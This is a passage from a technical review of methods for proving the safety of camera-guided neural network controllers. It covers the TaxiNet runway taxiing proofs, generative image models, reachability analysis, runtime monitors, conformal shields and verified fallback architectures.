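The generator's output has the same format as TaxiNet's input, so the researchers could connect the two into one network with four inputs: the offset, the heading and the two random numbers. They divided the states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, a tool computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any allowed random numbers could produce, which meant solving 32,768 optimisation problems in total. They then used the equations of motion to find the cells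 that the aircraft could reach next.

The analysis proved that an aircraft starting on the runway, within 10 metres of the centreline, stays on the runway if its initial heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge pointing outwards, which probably have no time to turn. For aircraft starting anywhere on the runway and heading within 10 degrees of its direction, the set of reachable states shrank for 16 seconds and then stopped changing. The aircraft therefore stays near the centreline from then on.

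These results depend on which generated images the proof covers. In training, each random number ranged from −1 to 1, but early verification results revealed odd images near the ends of the range, so the researchers restricted the proof to values from −0.8 to 0.8. Only 64% of the pairs drawn in training fall within those limits. Excluding unrealistic images is reasonable, but the proof doesn't cover any realistic ones excluded with them.

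### Larger images and tighter bounds

Tools of this kind overestimate the set of reachable states. Suppose the simplified aircraft is 6 to 8 metres from the centreline and its estimates are perfect. The controller halves the offset, so the aircraft moves to between 3 and 4 metres before any disturbance. A tool that records only that the offset and the estimate are both between 6 and 8 metres must also include cases where the offset is 6 and the estimate is 8, or the offset is 8 and the estimate is 6. It therefore computes a range of 2 to 5 metres, which is three times as wide as the true range.

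Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce this error by including the dynamics in the combined analysis, which preserves the link between offset and estimate. They also join several steps of the loop into one larger network, because rounding the result up to whole cells after every step adds error. Joining two steps shrank the set of states in which the taxiing aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 240.

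Cai and colleagues' second example shows how much the rounding matters. A simulated car travelling at up to 30 metres per second must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle up to 60 metres away. They divided the possible combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance. At 0.2 metres per second, the car moves only 1 centimetre between decisions, but once it might have crossed into the next cell, the tool must assume it could be anywhere in that cell. After enough steps, the tool can no longer rule out that the car has reached the obstacle. Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe when they analysed three steps together, but none when they analysed one step at a time, even with the car almost stationary and 60 metres away.

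Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett settled the remaining cells in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Besides working forwards from each cell, they worked backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one. They then showed that the car cannot reach those states. The table gives the results for images of 32 by 32 pixels. A GPU-hour is an hour of computing on one graphics processor.

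| Image model | Study | Cells proved safe | Unsafe cells | Undecided cells | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells are unsafe mainly because of the car's braking limit rather than its perception. The car can decelerate at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, so from a speed of v it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. In about 32% of the state space, this stopping distance is greater than the distance to the obstacle, so the car crashes whatever the network outputs.

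Akinwande and colleagues could not verify the colour GAN on their hardware because it was too large, so they replaced it with a "world model" of only 29,000 parameters. They had analysed almost none of its undecided cells, and estimated that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

The world model's extra inputs are physical quantities that determine, for example, the lighting, whereas a GAN's random numbers have no physical meaning. Cai and colleagues let these numbers vary between −0.01 and 0.01 in their GAN, which doesn't correspond to any known range of weather. The proof for the world model holds however conditions change from step to step within a stated range, so it covers glare that lasts for ten images without assuming that errors are independent.

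The type of network greatly affects how much computation verification takes. In about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells for a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters, but only 10 for a network with 1.73 million parameters that uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers. The larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate, so choosing the network that is easier to verify would make perception worse.

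### Images from geometry

For simple scenes, engineers can calculate the image from optics instead of learning it. In the pinhole camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the middle of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 500, a runway marking 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead appears 50 pixels right of the middle. If the aircraft could be up to half a metre to either side, the marking appears between 37.5 and 62.5 pixels right of the middle. A range of states gives a range of positions for every edge, which determines the pixels that could change.

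NNLander-VeriF, a framework for verifying camera-guided runway landing that Santa Cruz and Shoukry published in 2022, uses geometry to derive constraints on the image from a continuous range of camera positions and angles. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) write that it provides formal guarantees but allows only one type of change to the image, a rotation combined with a shift.

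*Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb et al., 2023) verifies vehicles in a given 3D scene. A digital camera has finitely many pixels, so it can take the same image from slightly different positions. If a tool divides the scene into regions within which the image does not change, it needs to run the network only once per region. The method requires a complete model of the scene, and finer detail or higher resolution makes the regions smaller and more numerous. Cai and colleagues consider geometric camera models accurate but unsuitable for complex scenes.

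Objects in a scene can also move separately, so Estornell and colleagues give each one its own transformation. In their example of a robot arm with two links, the first link rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates and also moves with the end of the first. The method computes upper and lower limits for every pixel of each link, then combines the links with the background. These limits always contain every image the model can produce. For colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, computing the limits took 4.3 seconds for a pendulum, 17.3 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart and 26.2 seconds for the two-link arm.

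*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses a geometric model to train a network and bound its error. The network estimates a camera's pose (its position and orientation) from an image of a flat object of known shape. The model describes the object as polygons, calculates where their corners appear in the image, and sets each pixel to 1 if it lies inside the object and to 0 otherwise. The model needs no training, and its images have 640 by 480 pixels.

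The researchers run the network, which has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, on images from a grid of poses. They extend the result to the poses in between with the bound

error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same image. L₁ limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and L₂ limits how fast the network's output changes with the image. For a road sign up to 1.5 metres away, the grid had 1.58 million poses spaced 50 millimetres and 5 degrees apart. The researchers took δ as 0 and L₁ as 1. With L₂ = 0.1651 and ε = 375.4 millimetres, the bound on the position error is 50 × 1.1651 + 375.4 ≈ 433.7 millimetres.

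The taxiing proof needs a bound of this kind, but the published one can be very loose. For a small copy of some runway markings, viewed from 1.2 to 4 metres away, the bound is 2.03 metres in position and 31 degrees in orientation. A network that output the middle of the permitted range for every image would be wrong by at most about 1.64 metres and 20 degrees. The trained network's median error was 0.13 metres, but a safety proof has to use the worst case.

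The proof also has a gap. Every pixel in the model is either 0 or 1, so a pixel switches abruptly when the edge of a marking crosses it, however little the camera moves. No finite L₁ can describe such a jump, so the proof does not establish the bound for poses between the grid points. The synthetic tests do not cover those poses, because the researchers drew the test poses from the same grid. Pixels that change gradually as a marking covers more of them would avoid the jump, but the bound would have to be recalculated.

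A finer grid would also take a lot of computing time. The model takes about 31 milliseconds to produce one image of the runway markings, so producing the 5.83 million images for that grid one at a time would take about 50 hours. A pose consists of six numbers, so halving the spacing in each would multiply that time by about 64.

### Networks that output commands

Some networks turn images straight into steering or braking commands. They produce no estimate, so a perception contract cannot apply to them. Modelling the camera still works, because the rest of the proof uses only the combined map from state to command.

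*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) verifies networks that turn camera images into commands on four simulated tasks. Each network takes a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels and has about 37,000 parameters. The model that stands in for the camera produces exactly one image per state, which avoids the overestimates that a GAN's random numbers cause. To make this model most accurate where errors would affect the command, the researchers cover small patches of each training image, measure how much the command changes, and give the influential pixels more weight. Training also penalises any difference between the commands for the original and generated images.

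Bounding 20 steps of motion from one small set of starting states took about 0.7 seconds. Using a GAN instead took about 1.2 seconds and gave safety margins between 1.9 and 69 times less precise. In a task where a cart must balance a pole, the method spent 800 seconds on an ordinary processor determining whether the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright, and left 8.18% of the starting states considered undecided.

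Twenty steps cover only 0.4 seconds of the balancing task, or 2 seconds of the braking task. A model with one image per state also leaves out changes in light and weather.

Estornell and colleagues also verify image-to-command networks, which have six layers and take up to 30,000 input values. The computed limits were useful for several steps, then became loose, especially for the second link of the robot arm. They were looser for larger images, but each image size had its own network, and the one for the largest images may simply have behaved less predictably.

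These are small networks in simple scenes. Watson and colleagues object that network verification generally works only for modest-sized networks and that realistic sensors are hard to model. *VISION-SLS*, by Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), controls simulated vehicles from images of at least 512 by 512 pixels without an image model. It uses a large pre-trained vision network to reduce each image to a few numbers and calibrates error limits for those numbers from data, so its guarantees again depend on samples.

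### Modelled images and real ones

The main objection to all of these proofs is that they cover only modelled images. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. An unsafe system can look safe if the model omits images the camera could produce, and a safe system can look unsafe if the model includes impossible ones.

The TaxiNet generator was trained on images of 200 metres of one simulated runway. If it cannot produce images of the runway crossing and moving shadows that caused problems in tests by Fremont and colleagues, a proof based on it does not cover those conditions.

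Katz and colleagues check their generator by finding, for each training image, the closest image it can produce for the same state. A distance of 1 equals turning one pixel from white to black. This check showed that the simple generator missed the dashes, but it covers only the images the researchers already had.

For the braking task, Akinwande and colleagues compare generated images with simulator images held out of training. In structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the colour world model scored 0.823 and the greyscale GAN 0.449. The only braking analysis that left no cell undecided used the GAN, which reproduces the scene poorly.

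In principle, a proof about modelled images can be extended to real ones. Suppose every real image is within distance r of a modelled image for the same state, and the network's output changes by at most L metres per unit of distance. Then

error on real images ≤ error on modelled images + L × r.

If the simplified taxiing network had an error of at most 4 metres on modelled images and L were 2, the 6-metre requirement would hold for r up to 1. Santa Cruz and colleagues include a similar term in their bound to allow for a fixed number of wrong pixels anywhere in the image. Their term doesn't cover a large obstruction or a change in light across the whole image, because these alter too many pixels.

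The term is harder to use with learned models. The colour world model's images differ from the simulator's by a root mean square of about 0.118 per value, which gives a distance of about 6.5 over the 3,072 values in an image. This is a typical distance, not a maximum, and the bound would be useful only if the network were very insensitive to its input.

Comparing commands is more relevant than comparing pixels, because many differences between images do not affect the vehicle. In the braking task of Geng and colleagues, the commands for generated and simulator images differed by 0.025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this difference had an upper bound, a proof could treat it as a disturbance. Conformal prediction could supply a statistical bound, but the guarantee for the whole system would then also be statistical.

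Nearly all of these comparisons use simulator images in place of real ones, but Santa Cruz and colleagues photographed the road sign with a real camera and found its corners up to about 3 pixels from their modelled positions. They also recorded 1,320 real images of the runway markings in a cluttered scene, and report that the pipeline removed the clutter and kept the markings. Their camera registers changes in brightness, and software reduced its output to black and white before the network received it. This removes much of the variation in light that makes ordinary camera images hard to model.

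## Can safety be enforced while the system runs?

Nobody can prove in advance that the simplified aircraft's network always estimates the offset to within 6 metres. Engineers could instead use a runtime monitor, a program that checks the estimates during taxiing and stops the aircraft when one is too far off. But the monitor would need the actual offset to calculate the error, and the aircraft's only source of information about its offset is the network. If the aircraft had another source accurate enough to calculate the error, it could steer by that source and would not need the network.

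### Monitoring TaxiNet's estimates

The weakest assumption for TaxiNet refers to actual states, but Păsăreanu and colleagues also generated a version about the estimates alone, which an on-board monitor can check. In their model, the estimates are enough to work out where the aircraft is. If a wrong estimate has put the aircraft in the right-hand band, heading right, the monitor accepts only estimates that make the controller turn left and aborts on any other.

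This makes the second premise of the assume-guarantee rule true by construction, because the network and the monitor together never pass on an estimate that the assumption forbids. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to confirm that the monitored system never violates either safety property.

They also calculated the probability that the monitor would abort a run, for two versions of the network. It tends to 1 for both as the run gets longer, but rises much more slowly for the more accurate network. The error probabilities in the study's appendix imply that the monitor aborts by the second estimate in about 8% of runs and by the tenth in about 49%. Every abort is necessary in the model, because the monitor intervenes only when the next command would lead to an error. Since the monitor turns every failure into an abort, only a better network or a more tolerant controller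 would reduce the number of aborts.

The result depends on two simplifications. In the PRISM model, the run ends as soon as the monitor aborts, but a real aircraft keeps rolling until its brakes stop it. The model also leaves out wind. If the camera froze and the network kept outputting "centre, straight", a crosswind could push the aircraft off the taxiway without triggering the monitor.

A monitor can also check the activity of the network's neurons. Păsăreanu describes rules, learned from this activity in TaxiNet, that identify images on which the network is likely to be wrong. If the monitor rejects several images in a row, the system could hand control to the pilot. Such rules might catch a misleading image even when the network's estimate is plausible, but they are learned from a finite set of images and are not proven to catch every error.

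### Allowing only actions that are safe for every likely state

A system can restrict its actions to those that would be safe even if its estimate were somewhat wrong, instead of aborting when the estimate looks suspicious. Scarbro and colleagues restrict actions with a "conformal shield", which has two parts.

The first part assumes perfect perception. For each state and action, PRISM calculates the lowest probability of failure the system can achieve over the following steps after taking that action. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most a chosen limit λ. The second part uses conformal prediction to make the network output a set of states instead of a single one. For images from the same source as the calibration images, the set contains the actual state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system may take only actions that the shield permits for every state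 in the set.

In the three-band taxiing model, if the set contains "centre, straight" and "left, straight", the aircraft may go straight or turn right, since both commands are safe in both states. If the set contains "left, left" and "right, right", the first state requires a right turn and the second a left turn, so no command is safe in both and the system is stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot that follows a taxiway centreline by camera. They collected 5,500 images, divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states, and included a small chance that a command has the wrong effect, as it might in wind. They set the coverage of the predicted sets to 95%, 99% or 99.5%, and λ to 10%, 20% or 30%. They then used PRISM to calculate the robot's probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing runs of up to 30 steps. For comparison, they applied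 the same kind of shield to the network's single best estimate.

Higher coverage made failure less likely, but it also produced larger sets and made the robot more likely to get stuck. At 95% coverage, the robot rarely got stuck and was more likely to complete its run than with the ordinary shield, but at higher coverage it was less likely to. Some of the reduction in failures occurred only because a run that ends with the robot stuck can't also end in failure. Scarbro and colleagues leave open what a stuck robot should do. They suggest taking another image, going straight, stopping or alerting a human, but not all of these are safe in every state.

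The shield's theoretical guarantees are weak. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if a system has perfect perception, takes only permitted actions and never gets stuck, it fails within n steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ at 10% and 30 steps, this bound is about 96%. They prove no such bound for imperfect perception, either for single actions or for whole runs. They collected their calibration images by placing the robot at random on the taxiway, but during a run the shield influences which images the robot sees.

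### Correcting the estimate

Miao and colleagues change the estimate the controller receives rather than restricting its actions. They reverse a perception contract to find the actual states that could have produced the current estimate, then give the controller the riskiest one. For example, if a car's network estimates that the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away, but the actual distance could be anything from 14 to 24 metres, the controller acts as if it were 14.

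This provably keeps the system safe if two conditions hold. The actual state must always lie in the set, and any command safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for the distance to the vehicle ahead, since braking hard enough for a 14-metre gap is also enough for a 24-metre gap. It fails when there is danger on both sides, as for a car in a lane, because a command safe near one edge can be dangerous near the other. Correction can still work well there if the possible states all lie on one side, but the proof does not cover the whole lane.

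The experiments used a simulated car that follows another vehicle and must stay in its lane. YOLO detected the vehicle ahead, and LaneNet detected the lane. To learn the reversed contract, Miao and colleagues recorded 5,000 pairs of actual and estimated states during three hours of driving and trained a Bayesian neural network on them. The network's weights are random, so its output varies when it is run repeatedly on the same estimate. These outputs form the set of possible states.

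The experiments covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six weather settings and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks' estimates, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. Correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73%, and caused no failures in clear weather. The corrected drives took on average only 2.8% longer than drives with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe just by driving very slowly. Miao and colleagues deliberately chose extreme fog and rain, so the 45 failures don't show how often the car would fail in ordinary driving.

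On test data, the learned set contained the actual state 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues found that in each of the 12 scenarios that correction did not rescue, the actual state was outside the set at some point. With the same networks and learned contract, correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third. The controllers may have led the car into different states, or differed in how well they handled a bad correction.

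### Handing over to a verified backup

All the designs above take their information from the perception component, which may have failed. The Simplex architecture, an older design for control systems, runs a capable but unverified component in normal conditions and switches to a simpler, verified backup when a monitor detects danger. It avoids relying on the perception component if the monitor has a separate source of information. The safety proof then has to cover the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the unverified component.

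The design needs a monitor that still works when perception fails, and a fallback that is safe to start in every state where the monitor may call it. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network.

The aerospace company Collins built a demonstration system for taxiing that was designed to meet both conditions. It makes three estimates of the aircraft's offset without using the network, one from GPS velocity, one from conventional software that detects the centreline in an image, and one from adding up measured accelerations since the last good position. The system uses whichever estimate is currently most trustworthy and, if necessary, commands the aircraft to slow down or stop. Cofer's team deliberately trained a network badly, for example on morning images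 only, and ran it in the afternoon. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These demonstrations do not show how often the monitor would miss a failure.

An independent estimate that is too crude for steering can still be good enough for a monitor. Suppose GPS gives the simplified aircraft's offset to within 2 metres, and the aircraft can drift another 3 metres sideways before it stops. To be sure of staying within 8 metres of the centreline, it must brake as soon as the GPS offset exceeds 8 − 2 − 3 = 3 metres. If it slows down first and can then drift only 1 metre while stopping, the threshold rises to 5 metres. Slowing down also gives the network time to recover, which is why the demonstration includes it as an intermediate step.

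Road vehicles need an independent check for obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In each, the automated system failed to detect or ignored an obstacle in the vehicle's path. The paper's monitor therefore checks only whether an obstacle exists, which requires no definition of "pedestrian".

The monitor uses a laser scanner and an algorithm with no learned parts, which separates obstacles from the ground by the angle between neighbouring laser points. Bansal and colleagues derived the minimum height at which the algorithm is certain to distinguish an obstacle from the ground at each distance. If it finds an obstacle that the network has missed and the car could hit, the car brakes. For stationary obstacles of at least a given height, this prevents a collision as long as the speed stays below

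v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the braking deceleration, L the computer's delay and D the distance available for stopping. In the simulated car, a was 7.5 metres per second squared and L was 0.01 seconds, which gave a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. The formula implies that D was only about 21 metres. The scanner had a range of 100 metres, but the analysis could guarantee detection of the back of a car, taken as 75 centimetres high, only at much shorter distances.

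In repeated simulations, Bansal and colleagues then removed the obstacle from the monitor's copy of the network's output. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the start. Above it, there were more collisions. In 16 clear-weather scenes from real roads, the algorithm appeared to miss 163 of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers inspected all 163 by hand and attributed them to inaccurate labels or to the algorithm splitting an obstacle in two. The guarantee does not cover obstacles that move towards the car, and the analysis does not limit how often the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there.

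### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

Braking to a halt is a natural fallback for a taxiing aircraft, although stopping on a runway can be dangerous if another aircraft is about to land. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so Cofer's follow-up project, on avoiding other aircraft, replaces the halt command with a conventional avoidance function. This function has to steer the aircraft clear by itself, which makes it much harder to verify than a brake.

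*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) makes the condition on fallbacks precise by defining a recovery set. This is a set of safe states in which the system can remain indefinitely using only sensors that do not depend on the learned perception. For a taxiing aircraft, the stopped positions on the runway form such a set. For a drone, the set may consist of states where it is on the ground in a suitable place or high enough to climb away.

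Before every move, the controller must find a plan that reaches the recovery set from every state consistent with the current estimate and its error limit. The plan may not use the learned perception. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the controller carries out the plan it already has. Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if such a plan exists at the start and the alarm sounds no later than the first estimate whose error exceeds the limit.

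In one simulation, a drone that relied on vision for its position had to cross a road without landing on it. The proposed controller kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a plan that would reach the far side. A controller that looked for a landing place only after losing its vision came down on the road. These simulations gave the drone a perfect alarm for vision failure, so they tested only the planning.

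For the alarm itself, Sinha and colleagues used a second neural network that compresses and reconstructs each camera image. It was trained on the same images as the perception network, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar scene. They used conformal prediction to choose when the alarm should sound. In a run where perception fails, the alarm misses the failure with probability at most

δ + 1/(K + 1),

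where δ is a chosen risk and K is the number of calibration runs that contained a failure. The limit holds even if the reconstruction error is a poor guide to the network's accuracy, but the aircraft then stops more often for no reason. It also requires recorded failures. An alarm that does not simply sound every time needs at least 20 of them for a total risk of 5%, and at least 1,000 for a risk of 0.1%. The calibration runs must come from the same mix of conditions as later operation, so a hazard that nobody foresaw is not covered.

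The complete method was tested on a simulated taxiing aircraft in rain, snow and darkness, although its perception network was trained on 40,000 images that all came from clear mornings. The error limits were 1.3 metres and 7 degrees, and the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline. After 100 calibration runs, the alarm missed no more failures in 900 test runs than the theory allows. False alarms were close to zero for total risks as low as 5%. With the total risk set to 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs cut short would otherwise have failed.

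### Safety against availability

A system that never moves is safe, so the main drawback of a monitor is that it can reduce availability, the share of the time that the system can carry on with its task. Bansal's car stays safe by braking for an obstacle that the network has missed, but it does not get past the obstacle. Keeping below 64 km/h would also rule out normal motorway driving, even when the network makes no mistakes.

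The error limit in Sinha and colleagues' method involves a similar trade-off. A higher limit causes fewer alarms and stops, but the controller must allow for larger errors at every step, so it drives more cautiously and less efficiently. A more accurate network eases this trade-off, as it did for the TaxiNet monitor, so accuracy remains valuable even when the safety proof does not depend on it.

Availability also depends on whether the system can resume. Sinha and colleagues do not let the system return to normal operation after an alarm, so a brief rain shower can end the journey. In the Collins design, an aircraft that has slowed or stopped can continue if the camera images again resemble the network's training data. That check may be wrong, but the independent position monitors keep running and can stop the aircraft again.
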